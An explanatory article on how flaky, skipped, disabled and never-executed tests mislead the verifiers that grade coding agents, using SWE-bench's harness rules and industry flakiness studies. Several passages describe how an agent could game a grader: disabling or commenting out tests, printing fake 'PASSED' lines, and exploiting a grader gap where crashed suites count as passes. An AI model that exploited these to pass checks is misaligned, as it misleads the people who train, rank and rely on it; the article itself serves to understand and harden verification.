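# How flaky and silently skipped tests undermine verification of coding agents

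## What does a test result say about an agent's code, and how can it mislead?

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a code repository and runs commands to complete a programming task. The people who train, compare and use these agents cannot read everything the agents write, so they rely on automated tests to tell good work from bad.

A test is a short program that runs other code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output. A test of a sorting function might give it the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. Large projects have thousands of tests, which together are called the test suite. Under continuous integration (CI), a server builds the software and runs the suite automatically whenever someone proposes a change, then puts a green or red mark next to the proposal. Many teams merge a change into the shared main version of the code only after the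 mark is green.

A passing test shows only that the code did what the test's writer expected on one input, in one environment, on one run. Anyone who takes passing tests to mean that the code is correct also assumes that the tests cover the behaviour that matters, that all of them ran, and that they would give the same result again. Flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on the same version of the code, break the assumption that results are repeatable. Silent skips break the assumption that every test ran, because the overall result reads as a pass even though a check did not run.

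### What a test framework can report

A test framework is software that finds tests, runs them and prints the results. A test passes if every check in it holds, and fails if one does not. The framework can also report an error, which usually means that something broke outside the test, such as the setup code that prepares its data, so the check never ran.

A skipped test is listed by the framework but not executed. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail*, part of the manual for a widely used Python framework, describes several ways to skip a test. A developer can mark a test to skip always, or only under a condition such as running on Windows. A test can also call the skip function partway through, or skip because a library it needs is not installed. A test marked as an expected failure ("xfail") normally still runs. The developer has declared in advance that it will fail, perhaps because of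 a known bug, and the framework records the failure without failing the suite. If the test passes after all, pytest reports an unexpected pass, which by default does not fail the suite either.

A test may also produce no result at all, because the process crashes or runs out of time before reaching it, or because the command selects the wrong files. When a developer or an agent disables a test in the source, the report lists it as skipped if they used an annotation and omits it if they commented it out.

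CI reduces all of this to a single status, green for pass or red for fail. According to the pytest manual, skips and expected failures are a way to deal with awkward tests "while keeping the test suite green". So a run with 900 passes and 100 skips can get the same status as a run with 1,000 passes. pytest counts the skips but shows the details only if the user asks for them.

### One patch, from submission to verdict

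SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, shows how a grader turns these outcomes into a decision. Its tasks come from real bug reports in open-source projects, each paired with the human-written change that fixed the bug, called the reference patch or gold patch. The agent receives the bug report and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the reference patch or the tests that came with it (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

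SWE-bench uses two lists of tests to judge an agent's patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the reference patch and pass after it, so they check that the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, so they check that nothing else has broken. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, in which a function crashed when it received the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The fail-to-pass test checks that the function now returns the right expression.

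Suppose an agent submits a patch for that bug. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* lists five steps, and they go roughly like this:

1. The harness, the program that runs the evaluation, prepares a container: an isolated environment with the operating system files and libraries that the task needs.
2. It applies the patch to the code. A patch that does not apply gets no further.
3. It runs the tests and saves everything they print to a log.
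4. It grades the log. A parser, a small program that knows the output format of that project's tests, searches the text for result lines and builds a table of test names and statuses. A decision rule then compares the table with the two lists.
5. It writes a report.

According to the code in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, a patch resolves a task only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test succeeds. The harness normally counts a fail-to-pass test as a success if it passed or failed as expected, and as a failure if it failed unexpectedly, errored, skipped or is missing from the log. The same rule applies to pass-to-pass tests, except that a skip is acceptable because the developers do not regard it as a regression. A comment in the code explains that the rule is stricter for fail-to-pass tests because a patch that made all of them skip would otherwise score as a full solution.

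The result also depends on the parser. The parser for jq, a command-line tool, recognises only lines that begin with PASS or FAIL, so skipped tests don't appear in the table. For six JavaScript projects, the harness counts only explicit failures against the patch and treats a missing test as a success.

If the log contains nothing the harness can grade, the patch stays unresolved, even when the likely cause is a broken environment. The harness can attach a label such as "out of memory" for later investigation, but the label does not change the score. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* also warns about progress lines such as "40 ran successfully, 0 failed". That line counts harness crashes, so it can appear even when the harness could not grade a patch.

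A verifier turns a code change into an accept or reject verdict. It consists of the tests, the environment, the parser and the decision rule. The environment is included because, as Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, the verdict depends on the container image, installed libraries, network access, and limits on processor, memory and time. The usual check is to confirm that the verifier accepts the reference patch and rejects an empty one. This is worth doing, but it covers only two of the many patches an agent might submit.

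### What people do with the verdict

Test verdicts can be used to train agents through reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and the training procedure makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The verdict can serve directly as the reward, 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and common methods compare several attempts at the same task. Benchmarks use verdicts to calculate the share of tasks an agent resolved, and readers rank agents by that share. In everyday development, the verdict helps developers decide whether to merge a change, usually along with a human review.

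Agents also run tests while they work, read the failures, edit the code and try again. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) class tests among the fast, cheap and narrow signals, which arrive within seconds or minutes, whereas it can take days or weeks to learn whether a team has accepted or reverted a change. They also distinguish checks that the agent's own system can rewrite from checks it cannot. The system can typically rewrite tests in the repository, which is one reason benchmarks such as SWE-bench hide the tests that decide the result.

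The same wrong test result does different damage in each of these four places. A developer who distrusts a failure can open the log and run the suite again, whereas a training procedure uses the score without checking it.

### Counting wrong verdicts

A verifier can be wrong in two ways. A false acceptance is a verdict that accepts incorrect code, and a false rejection is a verdict that rejects correct code. Suppose a verifier grades 1,000 patches, and someone with perfect knowledge knows that 400 of them are correct (the numbers are invented):

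| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Incorrect patches | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| All patches | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

The false rejection rate is 40 out of 400 correct patches, or 10%. The false acceptance rate is 120 out of 600 incorrect patches, or 20%. Youden's index, written J, combines the two:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate = 1 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.70

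*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses J to describe how much information a noisy grader provides. A perfect grader has J = 1. At J = 0, the grader accepts correct and incorrect code equally often, so its verdicts provide no information. Below zero, it accepts incorrect code more often than correct code. A grader that accepts everything never rejects correct code, but its J is still 0. A grader does this if all its tests skip and it counts skips as passes.

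J also shows how errors distort a score. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give a relation that for a benchmark comes to this:

share accepted = false acceptance rate + J × share correct

With the numbers in the table, this gives 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.48, so the agent scores 48% although only 40% of its patches are correct. If two agents face the same error rates, the true difference between them is multiplied by J, so a gap of 10 points shows up as 7. The score overstates weak agents the most. If only 100 of the 1,000 patches were correct, the same verifier would accept 90 of those and 180 incorrect ones, so two thirds of the accepted patches would be incorrect.

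J does not show which of the two error rates is higher or whether the errors follow a pattern. Swapping the error rates in the example still gives 0.70, but a team that fears bad merges would much prefer the swapped version. As for patterns, Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which do not depend on the submitted code beyond whether it is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on some other property of the code. An agent can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones. An outage that ruins one run in fifty, whatever the patch, causes random errors. Ding and colleagues found a systematic case when they rebuilt an offline grader whose stock of libraries came from the reference patch. They picked 11 tasks where this seemed likely to matter. The reference patch passed on all 11, but 6 of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted failed because they needed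 library versions that the grader did not have. Because the tasks were selected deliberately, the result does not show how common the problem is.

### Which way each fault pushes

Most of the asymmetry between flaky and skipped tests comes from the rule that every required test must succeed.

Flakiness mainly produces false rejections. A correct patch should pass all its tests, so a single chance failure is enough to reject it. If a patch is incorrect and some test would catch the bug, an extra chance failure doesn't change the verdict, though it may lead the agent to fix the wrong thing. Such a patch is falsely accepted only if every test that should have caught the bug passes by luck in the same run, which can happen, particularly if only one test covers the bug.

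The risk grows quickly with the size of the suite. If each of n tests fails wrongly with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them spoils a run is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 1,000 tests fails wrongly in 0.01% of runs, 9.5% of suite runs will include at least one wrong failure. At 0.1% per test, 63.2% will, even though each test passes 999 times in 1,000 and looks reliable on its own. A verifier that wrongly rejects 63.2% of good patches has a J of at most 0.37, even if it never accepts a bad one. To keep wrong failures below 1% of suite runs, each test could fail wrongly only about once in 100,000 runs.

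Independence is a strong assumption, because flaky failures often share a cause, such as an overloaded machine, and then occur in the same runs. When they do, fewer runs contain a flaky failure for the same failure rate per test. If all 1,000 tests always failed together, a 0.01% rate per test would affect only 0.01% of runs.

Skipped tests, by contrast, mainly cause false acceptances. If the verifier ignores a skipped test or counts it as a pass, a correct patch is unaffected, but an incorrect one may be accepted because the test that would have caught it was skipped. A different decision rule can reverse this. SWE-bench counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as a failure, so it rejects a correct patch if such a test is skipped because the environment lacks something the test needs.

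An intermittent fault in the software itself can lead to accepting a bad patch or rejecting a good one. Suppose two parts of a program sometimes touch the same data in the wrong order, and this makes a test fail in one run out of five. If the agent's patch introduced the bug, a single run will miss it 80% of the time. If the bug was already in the repository and the patch is fine, a single run will reject the patch 20% of the time. The failure in the log may look the same in both cases. The result of an outage also depends on how the test was written. When a database is down, a test that tries to connect anyway will fail, while a test written to skip will let the suite pass.

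### Stable tests can be wrong too

Some tests run and produce the same result every time but still mislead. Rerunning them or confirming that they ran won't reveal the problem, so someone has to read them or write better ones.

A test can mislead by being too strict or too loose. In one scikit-learn task that OpenAI describes, the test requires a warning with an exact wording that the bug report never mentions, so a reasonable fix fails on every run. Being too loose seems to be the more common fault. Gupta and Joshi conclude that tests of code mostly err by accepting wrong programs. They cite an experiment in which an automated attacker, making repeated attempts, found a known-incorrect patch that passed on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the human-screened subset of SWE-bench. That figure doesn't measure how often an agent that is honestly trying to fix the bug submits a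 wrong patch that passes.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three projects review patches by agents from 2024 and 2025. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. That estimate allows for the inconsistency of the reviewers, who accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged. Some objections were that a fix did not work or broke other code. Others were about code quality, so the result is not strictly a false acceptance rate. In a small check for the opposite error, METR found that the grader had rejected valid patches on only 1 of 27 issues.

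Weak tests are hard to tighten. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, tests that language models wrote for this purpose were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference patch.

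## How often are tests flaky, and what makes them so?

Published flakiness rates range from below 0.1% to 84%, largely because they measure different things. In a hypothetical suite of 1,000 tests, suppose 10 tests each fail by chance in 1% of runs, independently. Then 1% of the tests are flaky, 0.01% of individual test executions fail by chance, and about 9.6% of suite runs contain at least one chance failure. The share of failures that are flaky also depends on how often the code is really broken. In this example, chance alone causes about 46% of failed suite runs if real bugs break 10% of runs, and about 90% if real bugs break 1%.

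### Measured rates

Google's most quoted figures on flaky tests come from *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016). Later papers repeat them, including *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (Habchi, Haben and colleagues, 2021). In 2017, Google added flakiness rates by test size.

Newer figures come from Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, and the software company SAP. Atlassian's *Taming test flakiness* (December 2025) covers failures in the company's own repositories. For *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026), Berndt, Bach and colleagues ran existing tests of SAP's HANA database and three open-source databases 30 times each. The table also includes figures for the code-hosting company GitHub from *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020), for the browser maker Mozilla from *When Life Gives You Oranges* (Lampel,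 Just and colleagues, 2021), and for the German software firm CQSE from *Cost of Flaky Tests in Continuous Integration* (Leinen, Elsner and colleagues, 2024).

| What the percentage counts | Rate | Company and source |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 16% showed some flakiness | Google, cited by Habchi and colleagues |
| Tests, over one week | 0.5% of small, 1.6% of medium and 14% of large tests | Google, 2017 |
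| Tests, over 30 runs | 0.07% in SAP HANA, 0.6% in MySQL, none in SQLite or DuckDB | Berndt and colleagues, 2026 |
| Suite runs | 4.8% had a flaky failure that only extra reruns exposed | CQSE, Leinen and colleagues, 2024 |
| Commits (saved changes) | 9% had at least one red build because of a flaky test | GitHub, 2020 |
| Failed builds of the main branch | up to 21% in Jira's frontend | Atlassian, 2025 |
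| Failed jobs | 53%, or 67% on average | Mozilla, 2018 data, Lampel and colleagues |
| Changes from pass to fail | 84% involved a flaky test | Google, cited by Habchi and colleagues |

Google's 16% and 84% are compatible because most tests pass on most changes, so when a test that used to pass fails, chance is often a more likely explanation than the change. People easily mix up the units when they repeat such figures. Atlassian gives Google's 16% as a share of test failures, whereas Habchi and colleagues give it as a share of tests. Some figures can be converted from one unit to another. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch* (2026) cites a study of projects on Travis, a CI service, in which 18% of suite runs failed and 13% of those failures were flaky, so about 2.3% of all suite runs were flaky failures.

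Leinen and colleagues cite a range of 4% to 16% for the share of tests that are flaky at Microsoft and Google together. Habchi and colleagues cite a scoring system at Apple that cut flakiness by 44%, but we can't tell from that reduction how much flakiness there was to begin with.

Measured rates of flakiness also depend on how researchers look for it. Thirty runs have a 99% chance of exposing a test that fails 15% of the time, but only a 3% chance of exposing one that fails once in a thousand runs. Berndt and colleagues also used isolated containers, which prevent much of the interference from other tests and faulty machines, so their 0.07% for SAP HANA isn't directly comparable with Google's 16%.

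Longer tests are flakier, as Google's test sizes suggest. In *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness*, Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2024) analysed more than 1.5 million executions of SAP HANA's system tests, which exercise a running database, over 12 weeks. For each test, they calculated the share of executions that failed on a version of the code where the test also passed. They then grouped the tests by average running time and found that running time correlated with this share at 0.74 in production and 0.79 in a separate experiment. Averaging over groups hides the differences between individual tests, so running time predicts the flakiness of any one test less well than these correlations suggest. Longer tests may be flakier because there is more time for something to interrupt them.

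### Flaky tests, flaky jobs and failing machines

Mozilla's figure is the share of failed jobs that were intermittent, not the share of tests that are flaky. A job is any piece of work the CI system schedules, such as compiling the browser or running a group of tests, and it can fail because a machine disappears or the network drops. Lampel and colleagues give two overall figures for this share, 53% and an average of 67%. It ranged from 23% to 88% across the 20 test suites they analysed.

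Mozilla's *Firefox Test Health* dashboard now has separate categories for failed test runs, jobs that failed because of flaky tests, and "invalid" jobs, in which the infrastructure or test harness broke.

A build can also fail every time for a reason unrelated to the change under test, such as a colleague having already broken the main branch. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch* treats these failures as a separate problem because they are legitimate and repeatable. Any of these failures can look like a bad patch to a grader. Rerunning the build may get past a network outage, but it won't fix a branch that was broken before the agent started.

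### What flaky tests cost

Leinen and colleagues used five years of records from CQSE, including test logs, tickets and tracked working time, to measure the time and money lost to flaky tests in a project with about 30 developers. Flaky tests took at least 2.5% of productive developer time: 1.1% for investigating failures, 1.3% for repairs and 0.1% for building monitoring tools. Investigating a failed pipeline cost $5.67 on average, whereas automatically rerunning a test cost 0.02 cents. All the reruns came to about $3 a month, so the company decided to rerun failed tests up to five times instead of once.

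Reruns take longer at SAP, where system tests can run for most of an hour. In 2024, Berndt and colleagues reported that restarts after flaky failures used 500 hours of computing time a day, counting only tests run before a change enters SAP HANA's main code line. According to figures cited by Habchi and colleagues, Google spent 2% to 16% of its testing budget rerunning flaky tests.

The developer time lost to flaky tests is harder to measure. *Root Causing Flaky Tests in a Large-Scale Industrial Setting* describes developers at Microsoft who spend hours on a failure before discovering that their change didn't cause it. Atlassian estimates that it loses more than 150,000 developer hours a year to flaky tests in Jira's backend, roughly the working time of 80 full-time employees. The company doesn't explain how it reached that number or whether it includes time spent waiting for a rerun.

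### What makes a test flaky

An early study of 201 fixes from 51 open-source projects, summarised by Habchi and colleagues, found that the main causes were waiting for asynchronous work, concurrency and test order. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026) classifies by cause 559 reports of flaky tests that SAP developers fixed between 2023 and 2025. Concurrency was the most common cause, at 23%, followed by timeouts at 16%. In 36 reports, or 6%, the flaky test had found a real bug in the database itself. Three language models chose the categories by majority vote, and their choices sometimes differed from human labels, mainly because one report can fit several causes. The sample also excludes flaky tests that were never fixed.

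Asynchronous work is work that a program starts and leaves running while it does something else. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Uber that checked whether a program had called a function named UpdateInfo. The program started the function in the background, and the test did not wait for it. On a busy CI machine, the test could finish first and report that the call had never happened.

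A test that waits for an operation to finish can still fail if it reaches a time limit. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a project whose setup code had 10 seconds to clear a database and failed whenever the database was slow. SAP's developers used to set the limit for each system test close to its average running time, so a somewhat slow run would time out. Timeouts accounted for 18% of the reports about system tests but 7% of those about unit tests, which check small pieces of code and shared a one-hour limit. After SAP harmonised the limits in early 2024, the two shares became similar.

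Concurrency means that several parts of a program, called threads, run at the same time. Suppose two threads each add 10 to a balance of 100. If both read the balance before either updates it, the final balance is 110 instead of 120. The result depends on timing that the test doesn't control. In SAP HANA, concurrency accounted for 39% of the reports about unit tests and 19% of those about system tests.

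Shared state lets a test affect other tests or its own next run. In their 30-run experiment, Berndt and colleagues found a MySQL test that counts how often the program creates and destroys certain objects, and passes only if the counts are 4 and 3. The variables that hold the counts keep their values after the test ends, so the test passes the first time but fails if it runs again in the same process. Similarly, a test that relies on a table created by an earlier test fails if the framework runs it alone or before that test.

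Randomness can be easy to spot. In the same experiment, a language model wrote a test for the database DuckDB that filled a table with 10,000 random numbers and expected a measure of their spread to be exactly 250. The result should be close to 250, but it varies with the numbers generated. A fixed seed, which makes the random number generator produce the same sequence every time, would remove the variation. Tests that depend on the clock have a similar problem. For example, a test that saves today's date and checks it a moment later will fail if midnight falls in between.

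Some causes lie outside the program. Lampel and colleagues point out that a brief network outage can make a build fail, or make it produce a faulty program that later fails its tests. A test that writes a file can fail because the disk is full. It can also fail after a move to another operating system, because only some systems treat "Data.txt" and "data.txt" as the same file.

The evidence on limited processor time is mixed. Leinen, Perathoner and Pretschner (2024), in *On the Impact of Hitting System Resource Limits on Test Flakiness*, measured processor use in 232 user-interface tests from 20 macOS projects. The 23 flaky tests spent more time at the processor's limit than the stable ones, but their failing runs spent less time there than their passing runs. At SAP, tests failed by chance more often on slower machines, but not at busier times of day. SAP's engineers took the second result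 as a sign that their system spreads the load well, so that result doesn't show that overloading a machine is harmless. Memory can also run short. In early trials of the 30-run experiment, one generated test tried to reserve so much memory that it disrupted other work on the server.

Tests can start to fail when a project's dependencies, the outside libraries and tools it needs, change but its own code doesn't. This can happen overnight if the project always installs the newest version of a library. Hashemi and colleagues ran the tests of 116 popular JavaScript projects ten times on each combination of three operating systems and three versions of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. In 65 projects, the outcome depended on the operating system, the Node.js version or the browser. In 39 of these, the whole project failed in some environments before any test ran, for example because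 of its packages.

Many environmental failures repeat reliably as long as the environment stays the same. If a benchmark's container always breaks a required test, the reference patch will fail too, so the usual check with that patch will reveal the problem. That check can easily miss a database that is slow in one run out of fifty. The environment also affects whether a test is flaky. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 1,105 tests in OpenStack, a large family of open-source cloud projects, that were flaky in some projects and stable in others.

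Flaky tests often fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) grouped 810 flaky tests by how often they failed in the same runs, and found that 75% belonged to a cluster, with an average of 13.5 tests per cluster. Tests in a cluster tend to share a cause, so one repair may stabilise all of them.

### Do agents write flakier tests?

Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, compared Python test files from pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change. Agents had submitted 179,732 of the files and human developers 24,941. A script read the code without running it and looked for calls that often accompany flakiness, such as those that pause for a fixed time or generate random numbers. The "candidate rate" was 0.435 for agents and 0.301 for humans. For a random subset of agent files as large as the human set, it was 0.41. The difference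 came from two of the four patterns:

| Pattern | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers or current time | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| File access | 4.6% | 3.5% |
| Fixed waits | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Network access | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Jhanglani and colleagues define the candidate rate inconsistently, once as the percentage of tests that contain a suspicious call and once as the number of such calls in a file. The second definition seems to fit better, because if the percentages in the table are shares of files, at most 11.3% of agent files and 8.6% of human files contain any of the patterns, far below the candidate rates of 43.5% and 30.1%. But a count per file tends to rise with the number of tests in the file, so agents could score higher simply by writing more tests. The two sets of files also differ in other ways. For example, the script found assertions, the checks inside a test, in 16% of agent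 files but only 7% of human files.

A flakiness candidate is any test that contains one of these calls, so it may not be flaky. A fixed wait may be there to test a timeout, and reading a file that never changes is usually harmless. The search also misses flaky tests that contain none of the listed calls, such as the MySQL test with leftover counts. Confirming that a test is flaky requires seeing it both pass and fail on the same code. Jhanglani and colleagues planned to run 1,000 candidates from each group 100 times, but they report no results, so the study has no confirmed flakiness rate for agents or humans.

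More sophisticated detectors that work from code alone face a similar difficulty. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests* (2026) reports that some earlier datasets used repaired flaky tests as their stable examples, so a detector could score well by recognising the repair. The replacement dataset of 54,468 tests instead uses repeated runs to identify stable examples.

In their 30-run experiment, Berndt and colleagues confirmed flaky tests written by GPT-4o and Mistral Large, older models from 2024 that extended existing test files without running the tests. In SAP HANA, about 0.3% of the passing generated tests were flaky, compared with 0.07% of the existing ones. Only 11 generated tests were flaky, however, and nine of them came from a single file, in which the models reused a function that raises a counter without resetting it. The same function makes existing tests flaky too. In MySQL,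 0.18% of GPT-4o's tests and 0.71% of Mistral's were flaky, compared with 0.61% of existing tests.

None of DuckDB's 236,185 existing tests was flaky in the experiment, but 89 of the model-generated tests were. Of those 89, 72 required rows in a particular order even though their queries did not specify one.

Berndt and colleagues also tested how often the models copy flakiness from existing tests. They added a check that fails half the time to existing SAP HANA and MySQL tests, then asked the models to write more tests. The same check appeared in two thirds of the new SAP HANA tests and half of the new MySQL tests. An agent that ran one of these tests once before submitting it would have a 50% chance of seeing it pass.

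## How do tests that never ran come to count as passes?

Flaky tests give unreliable results, but some tests give no result, and the build can still pass. Sometimes the log records that a test did not run, and only the overall status omits this. In other cases, nothing in the log looks unusual.

### Tests that developers switch off

The simplest way to stop a test from running is to mark it as skipped, which in Java means writing @Ignore above it. The log and the summary still record the skip, but the status stays green. AWS test reports similarly separate the status of each test from the status of the whole report. A test can be SKIPPED, which means "The test case did not run". A report is SUCCEEDED if all tests were successful and FAILED if some were not. Those definitions alone don't specify which status applies to a report with 99 passes and one skip.

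Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, studied how often developers disable tests and what happens to the tests afterwards. They searched 122,000 commits from January 2015 to January 2020 in 15 open-source Java systems, including Hadoop, Kafka and Cassandra. Their tool recognised four kinds of change:

- adding @Ignore
- setting the equivalent switch in TestNG, another test framework
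- deleting the @Test marker that identifies a piece of code as a test
- commenting out the whole test

The tool found 3,111 changes that disabled tests, 530 of which disabled a whole class of tests. Such changes were 19% more common than renames and type changes in the same test code, which numbered 2,615. The real number of disabled tests is probably higher, because the tool misses tests in which someone commented out only the assertions.

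Of the 3,017 disabled tests that Kim and colleagues tracked, 41% were still disabled at the end of the study, 30% were active again and 28% had been deleted, so about 70% were not running. They describe the 41% as never brought back, although some may have returned after January 2020. Those tests had been disabled for a median of 793 days, compared with 39 days for tests that came back.

To find out why developers disabled tests, Kim and colleagues read the commit messages, code comments and bug reports for a sample of 349. Their breakdown covers 327 of these:

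| Reason for disabling | Tests | Most common cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a test failure | 133 (41%) | 81 during work on a bug, 42 flaky tests |
| Precaution while changing a feature | 78 (24%) | 62 for new or improved features |
| Leaving the test to be run by hand | 38 (12%) | 24 needed manual set-up, 13 were expensive to run |
| Trouble with an outside library or service | 21 (6%) | 17 were hard to maintain |
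| Design of the tests | 16 (5%) | 14 came unwanted from a parent class |
| Other | 41 (13%) | 32 had no stated reason |

Developers re-enabled only 7 of the 42 flaky tests. Disabling a flaky test stops its false rejections, but it also removes any protection the test gave against false acceptances. Many tests stayed off after the reason for disabling them was gone. Among 141 sampled tests that remained disabled, 68% belonged to issues that developers had already fixed, 22% had no record in the issue tracker, and only 10% were linked to an open issue. A coding agent with access to the repository can use any of the same four methods.

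### Tests that skip themselves

Other tests skip only under certain conditions, such as when a laptop has no database. These tests also skip when the database on the CI server is down, so an outage increases the number of skips without turning the status red. The reason, such as an unreachable server, may appear in the log.

A test that has run for months can start being skipped, even though nobody edited it, because someone rebuilt the container without a library it needs. The change is easy to miss unless someone compares the number of skips with the number in earlier runs.

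### Tests that disappear

A commented-out test appears in neither the log nor the count of skipped tests. The only trace is a smaller total, such as 999 passes in a run that used to have 1,000. Deleting the @Test marker has the same effect, as does renaming a test file so that it no longer matches the framework's search pattern.

If the framework finds no tests, the log may contain "collected 0 items". The SWE-bench harness detects this phrase but labels the cause ambiguous, because either the environment or the patch could be responsible.

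A smaller total doesn't prove a problem, because developers also delete tests for good reasons. In *Understanding Test Deletion in Java Applications*, Bhatta, Kendemah and Jha collected 24,431 deleted tests from the history of seven projects. In six of those projects, 91.4% of the deleted tests had covered code that developers also deleted. Another 7% still passed when developers removed them. For a fifth of these, the remaining tests exercised less of the code or caught fewer artificial bugs after the deletion.

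That makes about 1.4% of all deletions in the six projects, so an alarm that went off whenever the total fell would mostly flag harmless clean-ups. Checking whether the matching code disappeared in the same commit would help, but not enough, because Bhatta and colleagues found that 38% of the tests for deleted code were removed in a different commit from the code.

### Tests that pass without checking anything

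A test can also run from start to finish without making the comparison it exists to make. Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, use the term "rotten green test" for a passing test that contains at least one assertion that never ran. They give these examples:

- A test from Sentinel, a project of the Chinese company Alibaba, loops through a list and checks each item, but the list is always empty.
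- A test from Apache Flink, a data-processing system, has assertions inside a condition that is never true.
- Another Flink test returns early if a data type lacks a certain feature, and it returns early every time.

The log and the summary both show these tests as ordinary passes, and the test and skip counts stay the same. Martinez and colleagues' tool, RTj, finds them by recording which lines each test executes.

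RTj found 427 rotten green tests, which pass even though they contain an assertion that never runs, in 26 of 67 popular Java projects. Of these, 253 had assertions in a branch that did not run, 48 returned early, and 110 had unexecuted assertions for other reasons, such as an empty loop. The remaining 16 contained an assertion that always fails. Developers often use one to mark a line that the program should never reach, and in that case the assertion should not run.

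Some of the 253 may be harmless too. One test has separate assertions for Java 9 and for other versions, so any run will skip one set. Martinez and colleagues label such tests a special case. They don't report how many tests they examined, so their count can't be turned into a rate.

A log parser can make a similar mistake. For a C++ JSON library, SWE-bench marks part of a test as passed if every check in the log for that part succeeded. It therefore also marks a part as passed when the log contains no checks for it.

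### Runs that stop early

A test process can crash, run out of memory or reach a time limit before the last test. The log then breaks off or ends with an error that belongs to no particular test, and the closing summary may be missing. Whether the run counts as a pass depends on the script that started it. A script that checks the process's exit code, which is zero for success and another number for failure, will usually report the crash as a failure. But a script that only searches the log for the word "FAILED" may find nothing and report a pass, because the run stopped before reaching the tests that would have failed.

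SWE-bench has several guards against incomplete runs. The harness grades a log only if it contains one marker from before the tests and another from after them. It also treats a run as invalid if the exit code indicates failure but the table of results contains passes and no failures or errors. According to a comment in the code, this check exists partly because a patch can print its own "PASSED" lines.

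In the six JavaScript projects where a missing test counts as a success, every required test would count as a success if the browser failed to launch. To prevent this, the harness also checks for a sign that the suite ran, but it accepts a progress line such as "Executed 5 of 120", which doesn't show that the suite finished.

In principle, this leaves a gap. Suppose a suite prints that line and then crashes without logging a failure. If its parser records only failures, as some do, the results table is empty. The exit-code comparison does not apply to an empty table, so the other 115 tests would count as passes. This follows from how the code works and is not a known case of a patch that got through.

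The harness can even report a result from a different patch. It stores each result under its run name and task name. If a user submits a new patch under the same two names, the harness returns the old result and runs no tests. SWE-bench's guide tells users to choose a new run name whenever they change a patch.

### A release gate that passed without running its checks

Teams can let a CI step fail without stopping the job, which makes sense for an optional task such as uploading a report. The log shows an error or a warning, but the job continues and can still pass. This is dangerous when later tests depend on what the failed step was supposed to prepare.

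*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes how tests that never ran came to count as passes in a release gate, an automated check that can block a new version of a product. The gate tested detectors that look for certain conditions in stored sensor readings. The readings came from two data stores. During startup, the step that should have filled one of them with data failed, but it reported the problem as a warning and continued. Every check that needed this store then ended with the status "unavailable".

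One part of the gate was supposed to confirm that the detectors stay silent when nothing is wrong, but neither of its two checks ran. Another part tested for consistency and ran only six of its eight checks. The gate still finished in 48 seconds and reported a pass, and this went on for about two weeks. The speed was the only outward sign of trouble, and a fast build usually seems like a good thing.

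The pass came from two decision rules, both of which looked only at checks that had produced a result:

- One rule counted the failures and passed the build if there were none. If no check had run, the count was zero.
- The other combined the results into a single value and failed the build only if that value was "false". If no check had run, the value was neither true nor false, so the build passed.

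Neither rule compared the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run. The repair added this comparison and an "unable to determine" outcome that fails the build. The next build failed on the same six out of eight checks that the gate had been accepting. The build passed again only after the team fixed the environment and all the checks ran. Jeon wrote 11 tests for the new decision rule. Six of them failed on the old code, which accepted results it should have rejected.

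The repaired gate can still pass when a detector fails to find what it was supposed to find, because it prints each detector's result but doesn't use it in the verdict. Separate work later showed that one detector was working by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points, and the build would have stayed green if that detector had stopped working.

Jeon describes a single anonymised system, so outsiders cannot inspect it. Jeon explains in detail how such a failure can occur but does not indicate how often it happens.

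### How graders count missing results

To prevent a similar error, SWE-bench counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as a failure. The grader sorts the required tests into lists of successes and failures, then calculates the share that succeeded. Without the rule, skipped tests would go into neither list. If every fail-to-pass test were skipped, both lists would be empty, and the grader would set the share to 1, a perfect score.

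The grader's full set of rules is as follows:

| Result in the log | Fail-to-pass test | Pass-to-pass test | Either kind, in the six JavaScript projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Success | Success | Success |
| Failed as expected | Success | Success | Success |
| Skipped | Failure | Success | Success |
| Missing | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Error | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Failed | Failure | Failure | Failure |

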